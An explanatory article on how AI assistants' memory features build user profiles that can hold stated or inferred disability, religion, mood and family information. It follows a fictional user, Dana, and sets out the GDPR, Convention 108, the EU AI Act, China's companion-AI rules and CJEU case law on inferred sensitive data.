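# AI user profiles that record disability, religion, emotional state and social ties: privacy, consent and the law on inferred traits

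## How AI assistants build a profile of a user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. The model retains nothing about a user between conversations, but since 2024 the companies behind the main assistants have added memory, a feature that saves this information for later use. With memory switched on, an assistant gradually builds a profile, which is everything the system holds about one user and can use to shape its answers.

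Much of a typical profile is routine information, such as a preferred writing style, a programming language or a home town. But people also tell assistants about their illnesses, faith, moods and relatives, and a profile can include these too. It can contain both stated attributes, which the user gave in words or in a setting, and inferred attributes, which the system worked out from other data, correctly or not. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether an inferred trait deserves the same protection as a stated one.

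Dana, a fictional user, talks to the same assistant for a year and never mentions a diagnosis or a religion. She does tell it that she uses a screen reader, software that reads a display aloud. She asks it to keep her Friday evenings free when it plans her week, and to find kosher caterers for a party. Late one night she writes that she sees no point in her work. Another day she asks how to help a brother who drinks.

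### Settings, saved facts, searches and summaries

The simplest way to build a profile is to have the user fill in a form. Account settings record details such as language, location and date of birth, and several assistants also offer custom instructions, a free-text box where the user writes what the assistant should know and how it should reply. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, compares this text to the system prompt, the instructions sent with every request without the user retyping them. If Dana writes there that she uses a screen reader and wants images described, those instructions apply until she removes them.

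An assistant can also store individual facts from a chat, either because the user asked it to or because the system rated them useful. Sampson and Bogen compare the current conversation to a sticky note and this longer-term store to a filing cabinet.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a store of material, such as old chats, files or the user's email, when a request arrives. It finds passages close in meaning to the request and gives them to the model along with it, so nothing has to be picked out in advance. Dana's question about her brother could go unused for months, then be retrieved when she asks for advice on a family visit.

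Another method is summarising, in which a separate background process reads many conversations and writes a description of the user, revising it as new chats come in. Because summarising involves generalising, the description can easily include inferred attributes. A related technique, which Sampson and Bogen call user modelling, looks for patterns in the user's behaviour. It may compress them into a string of numbers, which can make it hard even for the developer to tell which characteristics the system has captured.

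### ChatGPT from saved memories to dreaming

ChatGPT went through most of these methods in little more than two years. OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024. The launch announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), described two ways of adding to memory. The user could ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT could pick up details by itself. In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler likes jellyfish, and when the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

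Willison (2024), a software developer, got ChatGPT to print the instructions it receives at the start of every conversation and found a tool named "bio" among them. ChatGPT could send the tool any text worth keeping, and that text would then appear in the instructions for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how ChatGPT used the same tool in chat records that users had exported and donated. In these records, a user sends a message, ChatGPT passes a note to the tool, and the log records that the context has changed. One example note describes a user's fear of failure over major career decisions. ChatGPT had written most of the notes in the donated records without being asked.

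At launch, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Under that rule, Dana's screen reader might well have stayed off the list until she told ChatGPT to remember it.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a later memory system in June 2026, saved notes depended on strong cues, such as a direct instruction to remember a trip, and went stale once the trip was over. In April 2025 ChatGPT therefore began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. It did so using the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that reads the chat history and curates memories from it without being asked. Free accounts got a lighter version of this wider memory in June 2025.

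The 2026 release builds the whole feature on dreaming. It went first to paying users in the United States, and OpenAI says a roughly fivefold cut in computing cost made it practical for free accounts too. ChatGPT now keeps a broad summary and updates it as time passes, so a note about going to Singapore in July becomes a note about having been there. OpenAI tests whether the system carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. These tests don't measure whether ChatGPT should have kept a detail at all.

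ChatGPT also draws on more material than it used to. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details. OpenAI's advice on sensitive information now leaves more to the user. Such information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and OpenAI advises those who want to avoid this to check their settings or use a temporary chat without personalisation.

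In 2024 a typical entry was a short note that Dana could find in a list and delete. Under dreaming, the assistant can build her profile from anything she has typed, including the message she wrote late at night and never thought of as information about herself.

### Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI

The other large assistants build profiles in similar ways, with different emphases. Google has gone furthest in connecting its assistant to a user's other data. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a feature that lets Gemini reason across Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Gemini suggested tyres for Woodward's family van partly because of road trips it found in his photos. The connections are off by default. Google's help page promises insights about users, "your relationships, and people in your world". To connect Google Photos, a user must turn on face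 grouping and mark which face is their own. 9to5Google (2026) reported that by June 2026 Gemini's voice mode could also use memories of past chats.

Microsoft and Meta also use data from outside the conversation. If the relevant setting is on, Copilot personalises its answers with data from Bing, MSN, the Edge browser and other Microsoft products. Meta AI has remembered details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger since the end of 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). A Meta help page, with text from about mid-2025, says the assistant also uses age and gender from the user's profile, and interests that Meta derives from the posts and advertisements the user views. A Meta AI profile can therefore contain inferred attributes before the user has sent the assistant a message.

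Claude's memory is based more closely on the user's chats and tasks. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves short topic files during a conversation, whereas an older version of the memory feature wrote one summary every 24 hours. Users can open, edit or delete each file. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats and retrieve information from them.

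The companies differ most over sensitive subjects. By default, Claude does not store information on topics such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. Users can switch these topics on, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something about one. It never saves some things, including criminal history and immigration status. Microsoft says that Copilot does not remember demographic or other sensitive data, except that a separate, optional feature called Copilot Health uses a health profile. Google's approach is less strict. According to Woodward, Gemini is meant to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive matters like health, but will discuss them if asked.

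All these rules require a person or a classifier to decide what is sensitive, and the companies' own examples disagree. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* illustrates Anthropic's opt-in for sensitive topics with a gluten allergy that Claude could remember for meal planning. 9to5Google notes that Google counts dietary preferences among the everyday details that Gemini's voice mode can keep. Dana's kosher caterers could count as sensitive or everyday. By default, Claude keeps sensitive topics out of its memory files, but the conversation in which Dana raised them remains in her chat history, where a search can find it.

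### How the profile reaches the model

A stored line about Dana has no effect until the system includes it in the model's input. In 2024 this step was very simple, since ChatGPT received the saved notes at the start of every conversation. Current systems select which stored information to include. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes this process using S for everything the system retains about a user. When a request q arrives, the system assembles from S a smaller working state C suited to that request. The model then produces an output o with probability p(o | q, C), so the answer depends on both the request and the selected state.

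Different requests produce different states. If Dana asks about restaurants, the system may bring up kosher food, and if she asks about a cover letter, it may bring up her doubts about work. C also need not copy anything in S, because the system may transform or combine what it holds. The system can therefore make an inference at the moment of use, from two harmless lines that no one had combined before.

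OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as location or dietary preferences, to word web searches as well as its replies. ChatGPT can also list sources, such as an old chat or an email, below a personalised answer, but the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

Developers usually supply the profile alongside the prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. They can also retrain a model on examples, and Sampson and Bogen think it conceivable that someone could do so with one person's history.

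### Guesses that no one writes down

A model can also infer things about a user during a single conversation and act on them without storing anything. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls these inferences a "user model". To expose them, its experiments made a model fill in a Wikipedia-style information box about the user, with fields such as gender, occupation and religion. In one example, the user had said only that they liked the gym and heavy weights, and the model had to fill in the gender field.

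Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested how far stereotypes drive such guesses. They built 14,000 artificial conversations with three small open models. In some, the simulated user stated an age, gender, race or social status; in others, the user only asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a group. The researchers then questioned the models and used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a trait from a model's internal numbers. All three models inferred traits from the stereotyped cues, most clearly gender and race. For some groups the guess persisted even though the user had said otherwise at the start; for example, a model could internally represent a man as a woman after he talked about clothing design.

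A probe's high accuracy, however, does not establish that a model keeps a representation of its user, although it does not rule one out either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Yida Chen and colleagues published in 2024, which read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a model with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A crude classifier that counted words and letter sequences, without a language model, did about as well using only cues in the text. It scored 0.98 for age, the same as the probe, and 0.92 for gender, compared with the probe's 0.94.

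Experiments that alter a model's internal representation of the user give better evidence. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including emotional state, with options such as neutral, stressed, angry and sad. They compressed the part of each model's internal state that carried its answers into 128 numbers, changed those numbers, and put them back. In Llama 3.1, this flipped 78 per cent of the answers about the user, compared with 13 per cent for a random change of the same size. Changing the model's guess about the user's income from middle to low also moved its travel suggestions towards cheaper options.

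The researchers asked for the guesses in this experiment, so it does not show how often a commercial assistant forms one unprompted. It does make it plausible that an assistant could change its tone based on an unstated guess about Dana's mood, in which case she would have no entry to inspect or delete.

### What Dana's profile might hold

After a year, a profile built by these methods could contain lines like these. All of them are based on what Dana typed, but she stated only half of them, and the assistant inferred the rest.

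| Possible line | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a screen reader | Her own words | Stated |
| Is blind or has low vision | The screen reader | Inferred |
| Keeps Friday evenings free | Her planning request | Stated |
| Wants kosher caterers | Her request for the party | Stated |
| Is Jewish and observes the Sabbath | Friday evenings and kosher food together | Inferred |
| Saw no point in her work | A message one night | Stated |
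| Is depressed | The same message and its late hour | Inferred |
| Has a brother who drinks | Her question | Stated |
| Has a brother who is an alcoholic | The same question | Inferred |
| Is under strain from family duties | The question and her low mood | Inferred |

The inferred lines could all be wrong. Some people with dyslexia use screen readers. The party may be for a client who keeps kosher, and Friday may be choir night. Kosher food is a proxy, meaning ordinary data that points to a sensitive attribute without stating it. Woodward concedes that Gemini has the same problem. It might conclude from hundreds of photos at a golf course that a user loves golf, when the user is there for a son who plays.

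Profile entries based on what a user said can also be wrong. Dana's remark about work was true of one evening, but the summary "is unhappy in her job" turns it into a lasting trait. The brother has told the assistant nothing, so any entry about him is not based on his own words.

### The basic legal terms

In the European Union, the main law on such profiles is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The information doesn't have to be accurate, so a mistaken guess about Dana's religion is still her personal data. The line about her brother is also his personal data if someone could identify him from it.

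The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it is legally responsible for that use. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the controller for ChatGPT users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to analyse or predict health, preferences or behaviour. An assistant evaluates Dana if it concludes that she is blind from her sentence "I use a screen reader", but not if it only stores the sentence because she asked it to.

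A controller needs a lawful basis for any use of personal data. Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. To personalise ChatGPT, OpenAI relies mainly on contract for tasks such as following custom instructions, and on legitimate interests for tasks such as tailoring features or suggesting topics. It asks for consent to personalise advertising.

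Article 9 adds a stricter rule for special category data. It bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also bans processing genetic data, biometric data used to uniquely identify a person, and data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation.

The ban has ten exceptions. The most important for a consumer assistant is explicit consent, which requires the person to expressly agree to a named use. Another covers data that the person has manifestly made public. The rest concern employment and social security law, vital interests where the person cannot consent, the internal work of certain non-profit bodies, legal claims, substantial public interest, health and social care, public health, and archiving, research or statistics. An ordinary contract and legitimate interests are not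 exceptions. A controller that handles special category data needs both an Article 9 exception and an Article 6 basis. These provisions remain in force in December 2026, while the EU institutions negotiate the GDPR part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

Article 9 of the GDPR lists religious beliefs and data concerning health, which includes disability, but not mood or family ties. Dana's remark about her work is covered only if it counts as information about her health, and her brother's drinking only if it counts as information about his.

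## Why disability, religion, mood and social ties are sensitive

The harms that Article 9 guards against can also come from data it doesn't list. Someone who wanted to hurt or exploit Dana could use facts about her health, religion, mood or family.

### Reasons for singling out some data

Discrimination is the most familiar reason. An employer who learns that an applicant is blind, or a landlord who learns that a tenant is Muslim, may reject the person and give another reason. Utrecht University's *Special types of personal data*, a guide for researchers, calls such data extra sensitive because others can use them to discriminate against or exclude people. Anti-discrimination law forbids many of these decisions, but the rejected person often cannot prove the motive. Data protection law can prevent such decisions by limiting what employers and landlords learn in the first place.

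Governments have also used personal records to find people they meant to persecute. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities routinely recorded residents' religion in their population registers. After the invasion of 1940, the German occupiers ordered a separate registration of Jews and used the records to organise deportations. Residents who had given their religion in the 1930s had no way of knowing who would later use that information. The Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the country, a death toll that historians attribute to several causes besides the registers. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry to destroy the files.

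Knowing a person's moods, faith or social ties can also help someone manipulate them. A seller who knows that Dana feels worst late at night knows when she is most likely to spend money or accept bad advice. A fraudster can appeal to her faith or pose as a friend of her brother. This risk applies to mood and social ties at least as strongly as to the traits on the legal list.

People also want some control over how others see them. Most people tell a doctor, a rabbi and a manager different things, and expect each to know only what they were told. A manager who hears that Dana is depressed may start to read every late reply as a symptom. If the information is wrong, the damage is the same, and she cannot correct an entry she doesn't know about. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, addressed this in Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on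 data protection. The *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) warned that "information power" brings social responsibility. The treaty required states to let people find out what a file held about them and have errors corrected.

### From Convention 108 to the GDPR

Seven European states had general data protection laws by the end of the 1970s, and they disagreed about whether some data needed stricter rules than others. According to *Revisiting Sensitive Data* (Simitis, 1999), a review of national laws, Norway looked for ways to grade data by sensitivity, French legislators wanted to ban the use of certain data outright, and Germany and Austria rejected abstract categories and judged data by the context of their use.

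Article 6 of the convention, the Council of Europe's *Automatic Processing of Personal Data* (1981), which opened for signature in January 1981, settled the dispute in favour of a list. The list covers data revealing racial origin, political opinions or religious or other beliefs, as well as data about health, sexual life or criminal convictions. States could allow computer processing of such data only if their own law provided appropriate safeguards.

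The drafters accepted much of the German and Austrian argument. They wrote that the risk to people generally depends on the context in which someone uses the data. They justified the list as an exception for a few categories whose processing they thought was "as such likely to lead to encroachments on individual rights and interests". They also allowed states to add categories, because sensitivity varies with a country's laws and society. They noted that trade union membership might be a privacy risk in itself in one country, but in another only where it was closely connected with political or religious views.

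The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive replaced the treaty's conditional rule with a stricter one, a ban subject to exceptions. It also added trade union membership and obliged Austria and Germany to adopt a list after all. The GDPR, adopted in 2016, kept this structure. *Sensitive data and lawful processing*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the regulation expressly added genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person.

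| Kind of data | Convention 108 (1981) | Directive (1995) | GDPR (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Racial | Racial or ethnic | Racial or ethnic |
| Political opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief | Religious or other | Religious or philosophical | Religious or philosophical |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexuality | Sexual life | Sex life | Sex life or sexual orientation |
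| Genetic data | No | No | Yes |
| Biometric data for identification | No | No | Yes |
| Criminal convictions | Yes | Separate rule | Separate rule |
| Mood | No | No | No |
| Family and social ties | No | No | No |

Some national lists of sensitive data once included categories close to mood and social ties. Simitis found psychological data on the Dutch list and family affairs on the Norwegian one, although the Netherlands planned to remove the former and Norway to redefine the latter. Danish and Icelandic law covered data about "social problems", by which legislators meant the help that people received in an economic, physical or psychological crisis. Portugal had dropped its special protection for data about property and finances. Most of these laws declared their lists complete, but all provided some way to reopen them. Simitis concluded that national additions reflected the problems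 of a particular society. If so, the fact that the GDPR doesn't list mood is weak evidence that mood data is harmless, especially as its legislators had never dealt with an assistant that records its users' feelings.

The Council of Europe's *Convention 108+*, the 2018 revision of its data protection treaty, protects some data, such as genetic data, by type. It protects other personal data "for the information they reveal" about matters such as ethnic origin, beliefs or health. The Council of Europe's commentary likewise separates certain types of data from data processed for the sensitive information they contain. On this approach, a caterer's order book full of kosher meals becomes sensitive when somebody searches it for Jewish customers. The GDPR does not have the Convention's wording, and much of the argument about inferred traits concerns whether it should.

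### Disability

Recital 35 of the GDPR explains why disability counts as health data. Recitals precede the regulation's articles and guide their interpretation but are not binding. The British version, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35 UK GDPR*, covers all data that reveal a person's past, current or future physical or mental health status. Its examples include any information on a disease, a disability or the risk of a disease. Such information counts "independent of its source", in the wording reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*. The sources listed, such as a doctor, a hospital or a medical device, are only examples, so a chat with an assistant can be a source too.

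Many disabled people would not describe their disability as a health matter. A woman who was born deaf may be well, and on the social model of disability her difficulties come from barriers such as films without captions. The legal category of health data can still cover her, because Convention 108's drafters wrote that health information may refer to someone who is sick, healthy or dead. She needs protection from how other people react to the information, whether or not she is ill.

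A user can reveal a disability to an assistant without naming it, for example through accessibility settings. Using a screen reader is strong evidence of a visual or reading impairment, since few people without one choose to have every menu read aloud. Captions are weaker evidence of hearing loss, because hearing people also turn them on when they are on noisy trains or learning a language. Large text is even weaker evidence of a disability, because most people's near vision declines with age. Captions become stronger evidence if the same user also asks for restaurants with good lighting for lip-reading, or for a company's text-only contact line.

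Disabled users therefore face a trade-off that other users don't. A sighted user gets usable answers without revealing anything about their eyesight, but Dana has to ask for image descriptions, and to get them every time she has to keep the request in her profile. The request is then included in conversations where it has no purpose, such as one about a job application. If ChatGPT uses it to word a web search, a search provider could receive it too.

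Developers can reduce this harm by storing the instruction without the reason. "Describe images in words" serves the same purpose as "the user is blind". A reader might still infer a disability from it, but someone with a slow internet connection could want the same thing. A system that writes summaries in the background can easily add the reason back.

### Religion and cultural background

App forms and design documents often have a field for "cultural background", but the GDPR has no such category. The phrase covers three kinds of information. Two of them, ethnic origin and religious or philosophical belief, are on the Article 9 list. The rest, including the languages a person speaks, the food they cook and the holidays they take, is ordinary personal data unless it reveals one of the other two.

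Suppose a user writes in such a field, "Kurdish family from Turkey, we speak Turkish at home, I fast during Ramadan". The first part states an ethnic origin and the last a religious practice. The middle part is only about language, since tens of millions of people of many origins speak Turkish. A developer who stores the whole sentence under one label has to either apply the strictest rule to all of it or split it up.

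It has never been clear what counts as data on ethnic origin. Utrecht University gives the combination of a name and a country of origin as a possible example, and says that pictures and videos do not necessarily qualify. States also disagreed about nationality when Simitis compared their laws. Estonia, France and Norway did not count it as race or ethnic origin, though the French regulator still wanted close scrutiny of any need to use it. Austria considered it "less-sensitive". The Dutch authorities argued that the rules on ethnic origin had to cover nationality to work properly.

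Belief covers more than church membership. Utrecht University notes that it need not involve an official religion, and the word "philosophical" extends it to convictions such as atheism. The drafters of Convention 108 also included activities that result from a belief. If Dana keeps her Friday evenings free for the Sabbath rather than for a choir, that is such an activity.

Users have good reasons to share this information. It helps an assistant suggest food they can eat, avoid proposing a meeting on a holy day, and write a suitable letter of condolence. Most of these tasks need only practical details. An assistant can find kosher caterers without a record of who the user is or what she believes.

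### Mood

A note that Dana was annoyed by her train is ordinary personal data, because mood is not on the GDPR's list of special categories. Information about her mood becomes health data when it reveals something about her mental health, which recital 35 expressly covers. "I take antidepressants" clearly reveals something about her mental health. "I see no point in my work" might be a passing complaint or a symptom, and a single message is not enough to tell which.

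An AI assistant can turn a series of unprotected remarks into protected data by drawing conclusions from them. If a background process reads six months of messages and writes "shows signs of depression", it has produced a statement about the user's mental health, even if the user has never seen a doctor. Recital 35 of the GDPR counts disease risk as health data, so "may be at risk of burnout" is hard to keep outside that category too. The law sets no threshold for how many remarks about low mood together become health data.

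### Emotion recognition and typed text

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules on reading emotions. It defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This means personal data that technical processing derives from the body or behaviour, such as facial expression, tone of voice or way of walking.

Several rules depend on this definition. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk. Organisations that use these systems must also tell the people exposed to them. The European Commission says this duty applies from 2 August 2026.

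The ban for workplaces and schools covers AI systems that infer emotions and does not mention biometric data. In its February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission limited the ban to inferences from biometric data, to match the Act's other provisions. For example, the Commission wrote that software analysing written text for the style or tone of an article falls outside the ban, while software that infers emotions from the way a person types falls within it. Although the example concerns an article rather than a private message to an assistant, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats it as a general exclusion of written text. The Commission's reasoning supports that reading, since the words of a message are not a bodily characteristic. However, the guidelines do not bind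 the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU could read the ban more broadly.

Whether the definition applies to Dana's late-night message therefore depends on how the system analyses it. The definition does not apply if the assistant infers from her words that she is unhappy, but it would apply if the system reached the same conclusion from pauses and uneven pressure on the keys. If she spoke the message aloud, a system that judged her tone of voice would be covered, but one that transcribed her speech and analysed only the words would probably not be.

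The Act's preamble justifies the rules by citing the weak science behind emotion recognition. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person varies. The same is true of writing, where a model has to account for sarcasm, politeness and exaggeration. The best argument for treating writing differently is that people choose their words more deliberately than their facial expressions. That is persuasive when someone writes "I am sad", but much less so when the system infers sadness from a request for help with a resignation letter at three in the morning.

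Even where a system uses biometric data, the ban seldom reaches consumer products. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that chatbots may detect customers' emotions from keystrokes or voice messages without infringing the ban, though the duty to inform still applies. In its July guidelines on that duty, the European Commission (2026) explained that it also covers analysis done after the event, and that the notice must come no later than the first exposure. One example is a pop-up before a computer game, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. The AI Act does not require the notice to give a reason, and giving notice does not make the practice lawful.

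The AI Act and the GDPR also classify data about emotion and health differently. Voice data used only to detect sadness are biometric data under the AI Act, but Article 9 of the GDPR covers biometric data only if their purpose is to identify someone. The Commission says that detecting that a person is sick is not emotion recognition, although the result would be health data under the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the Commission's guidelines do not distinguish a mood from an emotion. The difference matters for an assistant with memory, because a feeling that lasts a minute is of little use in a profile, but the assistant may well record a mood that lasts for months.

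### China's rules on human-like AI

In April 2026 China's internet regulator and four other authorities issued rules for AI services that imitate human personality and communication to offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, they cover text, voice and video but exempt work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the exemption holds only if the service does not involve continuing emotional interaction, so a general assistant that regularly comforts a user could lose it. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to reach providers outside China.

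The Chinese rules focus on what providers do with users' feelings. Providers may not flatter users to the point of emotional dependence, damage their real relationships, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions against their interests. They also may not make it a goal of the service to control users' psychology or replace their social contacts. Providers need a legal ground or the user's clear consent to share conversations with third parties, and must let users copy and delete them. To train models on sensitive personal information from the chats, they need separate consent or a basis in law.

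At the same time, the rules require providers to act on users' moods. A provider that notices extreme emotions must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user's life is clearly in danger or the user faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers can hardly meet these duties without monitoring users' feelings to some extent, though City-Yuwa's text makes protecting privacy a condition. European law barely addresses reading moods from typed text, while Chinese law in effect requires companion services to do it. If Dana used such a service, a despairing message could lead the provider to call her brother.

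### Social ties

Family and friendship are not on the list either, yet a fact about a relationship usually describes two people. Dana's question about her brother's drinking suggests that she is worried, and it may also be health data about him, since the drafters of Convention 108 included information about alcohol abuse in that category. Icelandic and Norwegian law once listed addiction specifically.

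A relationship can also reveal a trait that neither person has mentioned. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that publishing the name of someone's partner can disclose sexual orientation. A parent's hereditary disease indicates that their children may be at risk, and a grandfather's funeral at a mosque suggests the family's religion. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a user who asks whether a grandmother is entitled to rent protection. The question reveals information about the grandmother's housing, and perhaps her income, to a company she may never have heard of.

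She has not agreed to this, and her grandchild cannot agree for her. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, only the data subject, the person the data describe, can give explicit consent. When Dana switches on memory for sensitive topics, her consent can cover her own health but not her brother's. The GDPR exempts purely private activities, so Dana breaks no rule by discussing him, but the exemption does not cover the company that runs the service.

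The brother has his own rights, including the right to see and erase data about him, but in practice he can hardly use them. He does not know the entry exists, and a company holding only the words "Dana's brother" cannot easily confirm that the entry refers to him. A controller must normally inform people when it obtains their data from someone else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Deleting the entry could also remove something Dana wants the assistant to remember.

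Forbidding users to mention other people would be unreasonable, because nobody can get advice about a quarrel, an ageing parent or a violent partner without describing someone else. People have always discussed their relatives with friends, but friends usually know both sides, forget much of what they hear, and can be asked to keep quiet. A saved profile lasts longer. According to the OECD post, grieving relatives have read the conversation histories of users who died, and these may hold private information about other people. Dana's brother, or their parents, might then discover what Dana had told the assistant about him.

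### What the combination reveals

The OECD post describes an assistant's history as a portrait richer than any search history, with hopes, moods and medical goals in one place. Much of the extra information comes from reading the items together, as an invented calculation about Dana shows. Suppose that 2 per cent of an assistant's users are Sabbath-observant Jews. Of these observant users, 90 per cent keep Friday evenings free and half ask for kosher caterers at some point. Among everyone else, the figures are 15 per cent and 2 per cent.

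The free evenings and the caterers together make it likely that Dana observes the Sabbath, though neither clue does alone. The system should start with odds of 2 to 98. The evenings alone multiply those odds by 6, which gives a probability of about 11 per cent. The caterers alone multiply them by 25, which gives 34 per cent. Both clues together raise the odds to roughly 3 to 1, or about 75 per cent.

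The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent among users who do not observe the Sabbath. If Dana is an event planner with one Jewish client who holds dinners on Fridays, a single cause explains both clues, and the 75 per cent is far too high. Combining data therefore raises confidence in some wrong guesses as well as in correct ones.

Items about different subjects also reveal more in combination. Dana's screen reader, her low mood and her worries about her brother each give limited information about her. Together they describe a person who depends on software to read, feels bad at night and may have little support at home, which is as useful to a fraudster as to a carer. The combination can also identify her. Many people use screen readers and many have a brother who drinks, but a small town may have only one person who fits both descriptions and is also looking for kosher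 caterers.

Simitis made the legal argument in 1999, when the typical worry was a file of telephone or travel records. He regarded automated profiles as especially sensitive and argued that each item in one should also be assessed for how it might be used there. By that standard, Dana's Friday evenings deserve attention even though they are only a scheduling preference. Deleting one item may not remove what was inferred from it. If Dana removes the caterers, the estimate in the example drops back to 11 per cent only if the system recalculates it. If the assistant has already saved "observes the Sabbath" as a separate entry, that entry stays.

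## The view that inferred traits deserve the same protection as stated ones

If a user's profile says she observes the Sabbath, a hostile landlord can use that against her whether she stated it or the system inferred it. A broad reading of Article 9 of the GDPR therefore extends the ban on processing special category data to inferred attributes as well as stated ones. Under this reading, the ban also covers ordinary data, such as an order for kosher food, if someone could infer a sensitive attribute from it.

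Supporters of this reading add that a narrower ban would be easy to avoid. A company could stop asking users about their religion and infer it from their purchases instead. Users would then be worse off, because they usually remember what they wrote on a form but seldom learn what a company has concluded about them.

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind courts and authorities throughout the EU, has adopted the broad reading. Data protection authorities took the same view in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, which give the example of inferring someone's health from records of food shopping. Campaign groups that defend the broad reading include EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, and noyb, an Austrian non-profit that brings complaints under the GDPR. According to noyb's *Privacy win* (2026), profiling people's interests, habits,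 location and behaviour requires valid consent. That position goes beyond Article 9, since most interests and habits are ordinary data.

### An injured foot on a parish website

The CJEU's broad reading of health data began with a Swedish case. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a catechist, made web pages for parishioners preparing for confirmation. She described herself and 18 colleagues, and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. Prosecutors charged her with breaking data protection law, and a court fined her. The appeal court then asked the CJEU several questions, including whether the remark about the foot was data concerning health.

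In November 2003 the Court held that it was, because the term needed a wide interpretation covering every aspect of a person's health, physical and mental. Lindqvist had stated the injury openly, so the Court had no inference to consider. But it established that a minor and temporary complaint counts, and it relied on the same wide interpretation when it turned to inferences almost twenty years later.

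### A partner's name on a public register

The CJEU considered the question of inferences in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The claimant, whom the Court calls OT, ran a publicly funded environmental organisation. The law required people in his position to declare their private interests, including details of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. He filed no declaration. After the commission found in February 2018 that he had broken the law, he sued, arguing that publication would invade his privacy and that of the people he would have to name.

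The court in Vilnius pointed out that a partner's name can show that someone lives with a person of the same sex. It asked whether publishing such names counted as processing special category data, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

The wording of Article 9 gave some support to a narrow answer. It bans the processing of data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, but uses the word "concerning" for health, sex life and sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it decides, had observed that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link between the data and the trait. On that view, the ban would cover data that merely hint at a religion but not data that merely hint at a sexual orientation.

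The CJEU refused to draw this line between categories. It noted that the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal". It also reasoned that the regulation is meant to provide a high level of protection, and that the ban would lose much of its effect if it excluded data that disclosed a trait indirectly. The ban therefore covers data that can reveal sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

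OT had never filed a declaration, so nobody had read his partner's name or inferred anything from it. The Court considered only what readers could infer if the commission published the name. It did not limit the rule to minorities. A husband's name indicates a woman's orientation as much as a wife's name does, so the words "my husband" in a chat with an assistant would also be special category data. The Court did not discuss this consequence, which would apply to a very large share of users.

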